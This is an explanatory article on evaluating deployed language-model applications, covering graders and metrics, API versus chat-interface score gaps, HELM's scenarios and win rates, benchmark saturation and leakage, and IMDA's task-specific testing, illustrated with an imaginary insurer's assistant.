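# Evaluation reports for deployed language-model applications: factuality, bias, robustness and uncertainty

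## What an evaluation report is and why one score is not enough

An evaluation report gives the results of tests on an AI system and explains how the testers obtained them and what conclusions they support. Many such reports now cover products built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from a vast body of text to reply to what a user types. Companies use these products to answer customers, summarise records and sort applications. The people who rely on the reports often did not run the tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the reports' users in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. These readers may have to decide whether to buy or release a product based on a single percentage.

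### From test questions to a score

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares a test of this kind to a school exam. The exam paper is a set of test cases, usually with an answer key. The teacher is a grader, which IMDA calls an evaluator. The marking scale is a metric, the rule that turns graded answers into a number.

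An imaginary insurer has an assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy documents and recommends which claims staff should fast-track, meaning pay after only a short check. A tester asks it, "How long do I have to report a burst pipe?" The answer key has "30 days", but the assistant replies that the customer has a month from finding the damage. A grader must decide whether the two match. An automatic rule that looks for identical wording would mark the answer wrong. Most people would mark it right, though a strict claims handler might object because a month can be shorter than 30 days. The tester repeats this for every question and calculates the score using a metric, in this case the share of answers marked correct.

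The grader can be a rule, a person or a second language model with written marking instructions. Rules are cheap to run and consistent, but they miss paraphrases. Model graders can handle paraphrases at scale but make mistakes, so IMDA recommends that human experts check a sample of their marks.

A benchmark is a fixed, public test set with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Other test sets resemble the inputs one product will receive in use. The choice matters because a test can be well run and still measure the wrong thing. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to define what they want to measure before they pick a test, and to justify the link between the two. This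 link is called construct validity. A high mark on multiple-choice law questions would be weak evidence that the insurer's assistant can explain an exclusion clause to a worried customer.

### The model and the application

The application is the whole product that people use, and it usually has several parts besides the model that writes the text. In the insurer's case, a customer's message first passes through an input filter, which may remove personal details. A search component then picks out passages from the policy documents. The model receives those passages, the message and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the insurer. An output filter checks the draft before the customer sees it. IMDA describes all of these as typical components, and an error can enter at any of them. If the search component returns the travel policy instead of the home policy, even an excellent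 model may write a clear but wrong answer.

Testers often bypass these layers and send their questions to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. This is faster and easier to automate than typing into a chat window. Most evaluations of medical answers use an API, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of variability in chatbots' health advice.

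Testing a model through its API can give a different score from testing the chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and ran every question five times. They switched off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser session for each query and submitted each prompt to both interfaces within seconds. API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. They then tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API, using publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and different model settings, but could not reliably close the gap.

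Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Providers do not generally reveal exactly which model runs behind each chat window, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than from the layers around the same one. But the size of the gap matters more than its cause to a buyer of the finished product.

Testing the finished product also has drawbacks. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, deliberately uses APIs instead. When a finished product leaves out a cheap apartment, an outsider cannot tell whether the search component never found it or the ranking pushed it down, and may be unable to reproduce the finding a week later. The study acknowledges that, because it uses APIs, its numbers do not describe any product on the market. Unannounced updates can affect both methods. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026),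 an audit of chatbot interfaces, points out that companies often change systems without saying so, which makes even a system with a fixed name "a moving target".

Unlike these outsiders, the insurer can see inside its own application. It can test the finished assistant as a customer would use it, which IMDA calls output testing. It can also record which passages the search component returned for each question, which IMDA calls component testing. IMDA advises doing some component testing even when the answers look good, because an assistant can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly.

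Several organisations may be involved in one assistant. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The insurer, or a software firm it hires, develops the application. The insurer is also the deployer, the organisation that offers the product to customers. First-party testing is done by the system's own developer, and third-party testing by someone independent of it. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. One deployer was an insurer with a public road-safety chatbot, and its tester used a language model to write representative questions from the chatbot's source document. Singapore Airlines also had an outside firm, Resaro, test an assistant that searches documents for its users. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* argues that third-party testing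 reveals blind spots and builds trust. Resaro sells this service, but the argument about blind spots is reasonable because a team that wrote an assistant's instructions is likely to think of the questions those instructions already handle.

### The qualities that testers measure

An answer is factual if it is true, and grounded if the documents the system received support it. In a well-maintained system, grounded answers are usually also true, but this can fail when the documents are out of date. If the insurer extended its reporting period from 30 to 60 days last week and nobody replaced the old policy file, the answer "30 days" is grounded but false. An assistant that got "60 days" from another source would be correct, but its answer would be ungrounded. Testers with an answer key can check accuracy directly. IMDA suggests that testers without one check grounding instead, which is a useful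 substitute only as long as the documents are correct.

Abstention, or declining to answer, complicates both. A customer may ask the insurer's assistant whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes, and the right response is to politely decline. IMDA therefore recommends separate tests with questions outside an application's subject. But refusing to explain the customer's own policy is a failure, although a less dangerous one than explaining it incorrectly.

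Bias covers at least three different problems. The first is unfair decisions, where recommendations systematically disadvantage some group, as when the assistant fast-tracks fewer sound claims from one neighbourhood than from another. The second is stereotyped content in what the system writes about people, which IMDA groups with toxic and hateful text, separately from decisions. The third is political slant, a systematic lean towards one side. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported before the US midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Wrong voting facts are a failure of factuality, whereas a recommendation shows slant only if similar requests keep producing the same lean. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also lists the measurement of political bias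 separately from the accuracy of voting information. It found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot. An insurer can probably give slant little attention, but unfair decisions matter more because the assistant's recommendations affect when people get paid.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when users reword, misspell or otherwise alter a question. Consistency is whether repeated runs on the same input give the same result. Results can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A system can be consistent without being robust if, for example, it answers correctly about a "burst pipe" but gives the same wrong answer every time a customer writes "brust pipe". Wang and colleagues measured consistency as the probability that two runs of the same question would both be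 right or both be wrong. On that measure, too, the chat products did worse than the APIs, by 2.1 percentage points on average.

### What 85% and 88% leave out

Suppose the insurer asks two versions of its assistant, A and B, the same 400 questions about its policies. Version A answers 340 correctly (85%), and version B answers 352 correctly (88%). The test set is well above the minimum of 100 to 200 prompts that IMDA's rule of thumb suggests for a wide topic. Both versions might pass the insurer's threshold for release, and B looks like the better choice.

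The percentages do not separate wrong answers from declined ones. Version A missed 60 questions and version B missed 48. Suppose A declined 40 and answered 20 wrongly, while B declined 8 and answered 40 wrongly. Version B then has the higher score but gives twice as many wrong answers. A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, because a customer who gets no answer can phone to ask, while one who is wrongly told that the policy covers flood damage may not learn of the mistake until after a flood.

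The average also doesn't show how serious the errors are or which customers they affect. It gives a mistake about office hours the same weight as a mistake about flood cover, and it would not change if the errors fell mostly on customers who write in a second language. More importantly, all 400 questions concern policy documents, so neither percentage is evidence about the fast-track recommendations, which the insurer has not yet tested.

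If the insurer's staff wrote the test questions, the wording is also probably clear and correctly spelt, whereas customers' messages often are not. A pilot by NIST (2025) shows how much results can depend on the test method. NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail (red teaming) and with people who used them for an ordinary task, and scored the risk out of 10, with higher scores being worse. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot did worse with ordinary users, scoring 4.29 compared with 2.29 on fixed prompts. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and three for the television application. But each application's overall score equalled the worst of its three results,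 so a reader who had only that score could not have known which kind of use produced it.

Chance also affects B's 12-question lead over A. Another 400 equally reasonable questions, or a second run of the same ones, might have narrowed or reversed it. Testers can express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the score, and NAAIMES advises them to report one or something equivalent. If the insurer had also tested the versions by different routes, with A in the finished product and B through an API, a gap of the size that Wang and colleagues found would be enough to account for B's whole lead.

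Finally, the grader makes mistakes. If it marks 5% of the 400 answers wrongly, that is 20 answers, more than the 12 that separate the versions. Errors spread evenly over both versions would largely cancel out, but a grader that marks long answers too generously would inflate the score of whichever version writes more. Automatic marking can be accurate on some tasks. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 automatically marked items by hand and agreed with the marks 98.7% of the time, but many of their questions had short or multiple-choice answers, which are easier to mark than an explanation of an insurance policy. NAAIMES recommends keeping full records of the grader's work as well as the system's answers, because an average score doesn't show which answers were marked wrongly.

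Evaluators disagree about which of these gaps a report should fill first because they disagree about what a report is for. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), which introduced a set of benchmarks called HELM, treats comparison as the purpose, so every model should face the same tasks and measures as far as possible. The AI Verify Foundation focuses on whether an application is fit for one use. On that view, the insurer should test its finished assistant against the risks that matter to its own customers. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of reported scores, treats every score as "a claim, not a fact", so a report should mainly give outsiders the evidence they need to check its scores.

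## The case for measuring every model in the same way

In 2022 a buyer comparing two language models could rarely find a test that had been run on both. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reviewed the published results of more than 40 models. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. The team then chose 16 core tests and found that, on average, a model had results for only 17.9% of them. For their benchmark, HELM, they ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised that figure to 96.0%.

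HELM's scores are now out of date. The most accurate of the 30 models it tested was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The benchmark's reasons for testing every model under the same conditions, and for measuring more than accuracy, have held up better.

### The same questions under the same conditions

Results depend heavily on how testers prompt a model. Testers often use few-shot prompting, which means first showing the model a few solved examples of the kind of answer they want. Liang and colleagues gave every model up to five examples and the same plain instructions.

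*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measured how much the prompt format affects scores. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when each answer option was in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options were listed together after five solved examples. A developer who can choose the format therefore has a lot of control over the score.

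Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a public comparison that went wrong because the two models were prompted differently. Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.04% on MMLU with an elaborate method that has the model reason step by step. It compared this with a GPT-4 score from ordinary five-example prompting. With five-example prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

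Identical conditions are not automatically fair, though. Liang and colleagues found that the best wording of a prompt differs between models. One wording gave Anthropic's model 67.3% on a question-answering test but cut the score of BLOOM, an open model, from around 60% to 8.5%. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) ranked GPT-4 Turbo below the older GPT-4 in *HELM Lite*, a slimmer version of the benchmark, because GPT-4 Turbo was worse at following instructions. They were strict about format because a program that reads the answers needs the right format, but they accept that format hardly matters to a human reader. The insurer's customers are human readers, so such a ranking could lead the insurer to the wrong model. A defender of uniform conditions can reply that everyone knows about this flaw and can allow for it, whereas outsiders often cannot find out what conditions a developer chose for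 its own tests.

### A grid of 16 scenarios and 7 metrics

HELM calls each use it tests a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language. In one scenario, models answer questions about stories, and in another they decide whether film reviews are positive. Nine of the 16 core scenarios involve answering questions. The rest cover search, summarising and sorting text, and all 16 are in English. HELM aims to apply seven metrics to each scenario: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

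That makes a grid of 112 cells, and the team filled 98 of them, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 gaps are for bias and toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the models write no text to examine. The other six are in the two summarising scenarios, where, among other problems, the team could not specify how the ideal summary should change when someone alters the article.

Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy and left other qualities to separate datasets. If testers measure accuracy on insurance questions but toxicity on deliberately provocative prompts, they cannot tell whether the model that explains policies best is also the most likely to insult customers while doing so. Measuring both in the same scenario shows any trade-off between them. When the results are laid out in a table of scenarios and metrics, the empty cells also show what the team did not measure.

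Some abilities and risks rarely show up clearly in everyday tasks, so the team added 26 targeted scenarios. These test knowledge, reasoning and command of English, as well as whether models recite copyrighted books, write disinformation, or produce biased or toxic text. The full evaluation cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

### How the team computed robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity

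To test robustness, software makes copies of each question with typing errors or changed capital letters, and the model's score for that question is its worst result on any copy. A model that understands "burst pipe" but fails on "brust pipe" would get no credit for that question. For two scenarios, the team also used edits that do change the right answer, to check that models notice them.

The fairness metric works similarly. The software rewrites questions from Standard American English into African American English, or swaps terms that indicate race or gender, and checks whether accuracy drops. Where a dataset labels groups, the team also compares accuracy between them.

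The bias metric counts words in the models' output, regardless of accuracy. If the output contains five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each differs from one half by 0.214, so the bias score is 0.214. A score of zero would mean perfect balance. A second version counts only terms that occur alongside a stereotyped word such as "mathematician". Both versions treat equal numbers as the ideal by default, which is questionable when a model is summarising an article about a men's football team.

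For toxicity, the team ran the output through Perspective API, a widely used automatic detector, and reported the share it flagged. In the paper's worked example, the detector flags a sentence that calls someone the "son of an immigrant grocer". The team knew the tool had faults and chose it because other researchers had documented those faults thoroughly.

### Which metrics moved together

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated. Liang and colleagues think the correlation comes partly from how they measured the three. This is plausible because all three scores depend on correct answers to versions of the same questions. Some large exceptions don't show up in the averages. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories but 38.9% after Liang's team altered the text.

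In another scenario, models had to spot toxic comments. OPT's accuracy was 51.3% on comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% on comments that mentioned White people. When the comments contained typing errors and similar changes, accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3%, respectively. A buyer who saw only the first two figures would conclude that the model treated the groups alike.

Other metrics conflicted with each other. Models that did better on fairness tended to write less evenly about men and women, with an average correlation above 0.5. The model T0++ was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least biased on gender. On a targeted test with questions whose text did not settle the answer, only the three most accurate models gave answers that leaned towards common social stereotypes. These results are the best evidence for the multi-metric approach, since a buyer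 who looked only at accuracy would have unknowingly chosen a model with this bias.

### How a third model can change the winner

HELM's scenarios use different accuracy measures, so averaging them makes little sense. HELM instead ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a given model beats in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. On accuracy, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons.

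Suppose the insurer compares models X and Y in five scenarios, then adds Z, a smaller model from the maker of Y. The scores are invented percentages.

| Scenario | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| Science | 75 | 72 | 71 |
| Law | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| Medicine | 60 | 66 | 64 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 58 | 55 |
| Win rate, X and Y only | 60% | 40% | – |
| Win rate, all three | 60% | 70% | 20% |

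When only models X and Y are compared, X wins three of the five scenarios and leads with a win rate of 60%. Model Z is then added, while the answers from X and Y stay the same. X beats Z in the same three scenarios, so its win rate stays at 60%. Y beats Z in all five, which gives Y seven wins out of ten and moves it into first place.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that HELM's top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included a weaker Cohere model. They expect such cases to be common because developers often release a model in several sizes. The ranking also changed often when they simulated other, equally reasonable choices of scenarios. They concluded that arguing about HELM's top model was "pointless", although HELM's scores could still separate models a few places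 apart.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged in *HELM Lite* that a win rate cannot be interpreted without the list of models compared. Stanford CRFM did not always use win rates, and reported mean scores instead on a leaderboard for Arabic in December 2025.

### What HELM had become by 2026

*HELM Lite* also dropped much of the original grid. It omitted the robustness and fairness tests because their results had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because many newer models no longer provided the probabilities needed to compute it. It left safety to a separate project.

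HELM grew into a software framework with a family of leaderboards. Its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists work on medicine, finance, images and audio. The project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers still fix the code, but under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* they will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Buyers can therefore no longer rely on HELM to compare the latest models.

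### One number for buyers who must choose

Before the insurer can use a grid of results to choose a model, somebody has to decide how much each result counts. The argument for a composite index, which combines many results into a single number, is that a published formula at least weights them in the same way for every model. One current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. In an August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the index as a "synthesis metric for developers".

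Critics of such indices reply that the weights are value judgements, and that readers who see only the total will not notice them. The weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1 gave 16% to a test of work at a computer's command line and 4% to a measure of how well models avoid making up answers. A 50-point improvement in avoiding made-up answers would thus have added 2 points to the index, as much as a 12.5-point improvement on the command-line test. Those weights might suit a software company, but the insurer would probably want something closer to the reverse.

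The total can also hide an uneven profile. A breakdown by Raschka, who tracks the index, gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. If the insurer ignored coding and science and averaged the other two scores, it would get about 36.

Artificial Analysis partly answers this criticism with separate indices for different professions. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge, and the weights reflect how often a task comes up in the field. Such an index is more relevant to an insurer, but a task's frequency is a poor guide to the harm a mistake would do. Few customers may ever ask about flood cover, for example, but a wrong answer could still do serious harm.

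### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Testing every model under the same conditions makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't make the scores relevant. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their test was valid. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers.

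The review uses AIME, a mathematics competition, to show how a familiar exam can mislead. Students sit AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because judging validity is partly subjective. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

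HELM had its own validity problems. Bommasani, Liang and Lee report in *Language Models are Changing AI* that human judges preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries in standard datasets. An automatic metric that rewards similarity to those references can therefore give a good summary a low score, even when every model is tested under the same conditions. The close link between accuracy, robustness and fairness is also a concern. Bean and colleagues note that a valid test should agree with tests of similar qualities and not with tests of different ones. If robustness scores mostly repeat accuracy scores, they may add little information about robustness.

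*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM as "far ahead of standard practice" but finds that it has little power to predict or explain how a model will do elsewhere. For example, HELM's only dataset for judging the tone of a text consisted of film reviews. A model that does well on those may still misjudge the tone of a complaint to an insurer.

HELM largely anticipated this objection and listed many missing scenarios. Defenders can add that a buyer needs only the ranking of the models, not their exact scores, to carry over to a new task. But HELM's results give some reason to doubt that even the ranking carries over. GPT-4 led the *HELM Lite* ranking overall, while Yi, a much smaller model, was best at questions about stories and Llama 2 was best at answering factual questions from memory.

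### Saturated and leaked tests

A common benchmark also becomes less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest result anyone has reached. They divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would produce, and call the result *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

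That count depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few huge test sets from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test with 10,000 questions, they treat it as having 100. This gives an *R* of 0.45 and an index of 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, *R* is 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When the team reran the analysis with full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore better supported than the figure of 29.

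Saturation is not always a failure. If a test is valid and the top five models all score nearly perfectly, the task may be solved, and the insurer can choose among them on price.

Leakage is more damaging because it can make a score meaningless. Benchmark questions are often public, so they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. The HELM paper acknowledges only a limited understanding of how much this had affected its results. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates the danger by deliberately training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on nine *HELM Lite* scenarios and testing it on the one left out. Training on the right scenarios could earn the model strong leaderboard scores, but the ability did not carry over to the held-out scenario.

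Defenders of common benchmarks usually propose keeping the test questions private. This guards against leakage, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen, but a private test can still become saturated, or too easy. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones, which is too few to settle the matter. Larger test sets and expert-written questions look more promising against saturation, since both were associated with lower saturation in the study.

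The other common reply is to keep replacing the tests. Artificial Analysis does this often. Five of the ten components in its June index had disappeared by version 5.0.1, and newer editions had replaced others. This keeps the index useful for choosing among current models, but it breaks comparisons over time. The company gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August under version 4.1.1, which nobody can sensibly compare with a version 5 score. Testers would have to run the older model again on the new tests, which they can do only while its developer still offers it.

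## The case for testing each application on its own task

An insurer that has built an assistant needs to know whether that assistant, with its particular instructions, documents and filters, gives the insurer's customers reliable answers. Knowing which model is best at mathematics is of little help. On this view, only testing the finished application on cases like those it will handle can show that it is fit for use.

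IMDA's *Starter Kit*, which draws on tests at more than 30 companies, turns this view into a procedure. The developer identifies the relevant risks and sets thresholds, runs the tests, and then assesses the results. IMDA sets no single pass mark for all applications, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries.

### Choosing the risks

The *Starter Kit* covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to get past an application's safeguards. Few developers have the resources to test all five thoroughly. IMDA suggests listing the application's common uses, asking which risks apply to each, and concentrating on the risks that could do serious harm.

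IMDA's example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on what care they need. A summary could omit a condition or invent one. The advice could be wrong, or could systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients. Data leaks are less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot.

The insurer's assistant is mainly used to answer questions about policies, where the main risk is inaccuracy, and to recommend claims for fast-tracking, where the main risk is bias. Staff review the recommendations, which lowers the risk, but IMDA warns that human review becomes less dependable when an application produces more output than people can check carefully. For example, a claims handler who has to review 300 recommendations in a day may start approving them without reading them.

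### Setting thresholds before the test

IMDA advises developers to set the threshold before they test. This makes them decide which failures they could accept and stops them from changing the threshold to suit the results.

Some failures are so serious that the threshold should be zero. IMDA calls such a threshold a hard gate and gives the example of harmful content about self-harm. Passing a hard gate shows only that the developer has dealt with the cases in the test, and the application may still fail in the same way on other cases.

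For less serious failures, IMDA suggests requiring the application to do at least as well as the staff who used to do the work, its previous version, a competing product or its underlying model. If none of these is available, the developer can run a small trial and base the threshold on the result.

Litmus, a testing service from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), combines both kinds of threshold. It sends government chatbots 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate responses. By default, 95% of the responses must be safe, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe ones. GovTech reasons that most users will not attack a chatbot persistently and that no application can resist every attack. This is a good reason to tolerate some failures, but it does not justify choosing 95% rather than 93% or 98%. GovTech investigates every case of the most serious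 failures, such as output that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

Suppose the insurer's telephone staff answer 85% of a set of policy questions correctly. The insurer requires the assistant to do at least as well and, as a hard gate, never to tell customers that they have flood cover when they do not.

### Building the test set

A good test set resembles the application's real work in content and form. IMDA also asks for breadth, meaning a range of topics that includes unusual cases, and depth, such as questions of varying difficulty. The test set should represent different kinds of users, from experts to novices and from the well-meaning to the malicious.

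Records of real use are the best guide to what people will ask. In the 250,000 conversations it examined, Anthropic found very few requests for voting advice and more questions about things like where candidates stood on an issue. A test made up only of requests for voting advice would have missed most of what people wanted to know.

A test with the same mix of questions as real use can contain too few about rare but serious matters. If 3% of customers' messages to the insurer concern floods, a proportional test of 400 questions would include only 12 about floods. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so the insurer rebuilds its test with 50 flood questions. Version B of the assistant again answers 352 of the 400 correctly.

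| | Flood | Other topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers' messages | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| Questions in a proportional test | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Questions in the rebuilt test | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Version B's correct answers | 37 (74%) | 315 (90%) | 352 (88%) |

The 88% total now gives floods more weight than they have in real use. To estimate how often customers would get a correct answer, the insurer weights each score by the share of messages it covers: 0.03 × 74% + 0.97 × 90% = 89.5%. The report should give this figure and the flood score separately, because the assistant's weakness on floods barely lowers the weighted average.

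IMDA's minimums are rules of thumb, and it says there is no "magic number". They are too small to find very rare failures. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation both state that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure. This strengthens IMDA's broader point that developers also need people or software to search actively for rare failures, because a fixed list of questions will probably miss them.

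Subject experts should help write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of summarizing a colonoscopy report. A standard metric may give every fact equal weight, but a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong could be useless even if the rest is correct.

Developers often lack enough real examples, so they use a language model to write questions and answers from the application's own documents. These synthetic cases are easy to produce, but a model that writes a question from a policy clause is likely to reuse the clause's wording. This makes the clause easier to find than it would be from a customer's message. IMDA also warns that another document may answer the same question, in which case the tester could penalise the search component for returning a good source.

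Synthetic cases are especially useful for testing whether an application declines questions it cannot answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, writes questions from a set of documents and then removes the relevant information, one piece at a time. The application should decline to answer a question once the tool has removed its source.

### Finding the part that failed

Output testing shows whether the application's answers are good enough, and component testing helps explain why when they are not. IMDA compares an assistant that searches documents to a student in an open-book exam. A student who gives a wrong answer may have opened the wrong chapter or misunderstood the right one.

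Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant, "Am I covered if my basement floods?" The correct answer depends on two passages, a flood exclusion and an extension that some customers buy. The search component returns five passages, including the extension but not the exclusion, and the assistant wrongly tells the customer that the policy covers the damage.

An output test would show that the answer is wrong but not why. To find the cause, the insurer compares the five passages the search returned with the two it should have returned. The search found one of the two, so its recall, the share of needed passages it found, is 50%. One of the five returned passages was needed, so its precision is 20%. The exclusion never reached the model, so the insurer should fix the search first. If both passages had reached the model, the insurer would instead check whether the answer was grounded in them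 and perhaps rewrite the system prompt.

IMDA recommends improving recall first, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. But if recall is high and the answers are still poor, the model may be receiving too much irrelevant text.

Developers can also switch off a component and see what changes. If the assistant still answers a question about the policy correctly without its search component, the model may be relying on what it learned in training. That answer could become wrong if the insurer changes the policy.

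### Assessing the results and testing again

Version B scores 88% and passes the insurer's 85% threshold. But if 3 of its 13 failures on flood questions were false assurances of cover, it fails the hard gate and the insurer should not release it. IMDA similarly warns that an application with 99% accuracy could still give dangerous answers in the remaining 1%. It advises testers to break the results down by topic and read the failed answers. Sometimes the grader has marked a correct answer as wrong.

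IMDA allows developers to change a threshold after the test if they have evidence for the change and document it. This is reasonable in principle. For example, if staff start to check every answer about floods before it reaches the customer, the insurer can tolerate more mistakes in the assistant's drafts. But a team with a launch deadline could use the same rule to justify a threshold that is easier to pass. Readers therefore need to see both the original and final thresholds.

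Fixing one problem can cause another. If the insurer instructs the assistant to be more careful about water damage, it may start refusing to answer simple questions about burst pipes. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change, such as a new model, system prompt or feature. For scheduled reviews, a smaller selection of the original questions can be enough. The developer should also add any topics that user complaints show the test missed.

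### What happened when companies tried it

The AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched deployers with outside testing firms and applied this approach to 17 applications. Each had to be in use or intended for use. Twelve were for companies' own staff and five for outside users. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, and testers rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for offensive or unsafe content.

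The main difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 teams, was finding suitable test data. Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

An application at Changi General Hospital summarised medical reports and recommended how to monitor each patient. The tester, Softserve, initially judged only the final output. It later also checked the facts that the model had extracted from the reports, and whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the standard medical guideline. The guideline works as a fixed decision tree, so ordinary code could do both of these checks without a second language model.

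AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes another of the tests in detail. Tookitaki sells software that helps financial institutions investigate possible money laundering, and its assistant, FinMate, summarises the alerts. Resaro tested 400 summaries. Of these, 200 were in English and covered alerts involving from one or two people to five or more. Another 100 were in Mandarin, and the last 100 came from data that Resaro had deliberately damaged with errors such as misspelt names, wrongly formatted dates and negative ages.

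Resaro had generated the alerts itself, so it knew which facts each summary should contain. It extracted the names, dates, amounts and other key details from FinMate's text and compared them with the originals. It also sent FinMate's chatbot 300 questions, including attempts to obtain information that the user had no right to see. The work took Resaro about 120 hours and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost about 290 Singapore dollars, partly because a supplier provided free access to a model. The biggest limitation was the lack of real client data, so Resaro's damaged records reflect its own guesses about what goes wrong in a bank.

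For Singapore Airlines, Resaro tested a search assistant on the airline's public website. The airline already had safeguards against several risks, so the test focused on inaccurate and incomplete answers. A customer given the wrong travel requirements, for instance, could lose money. About two-thirds of the 2,800 test questions were fully synthetic. The rest came from the airline's own tests and were altered with synonyms and spelling mistakes.

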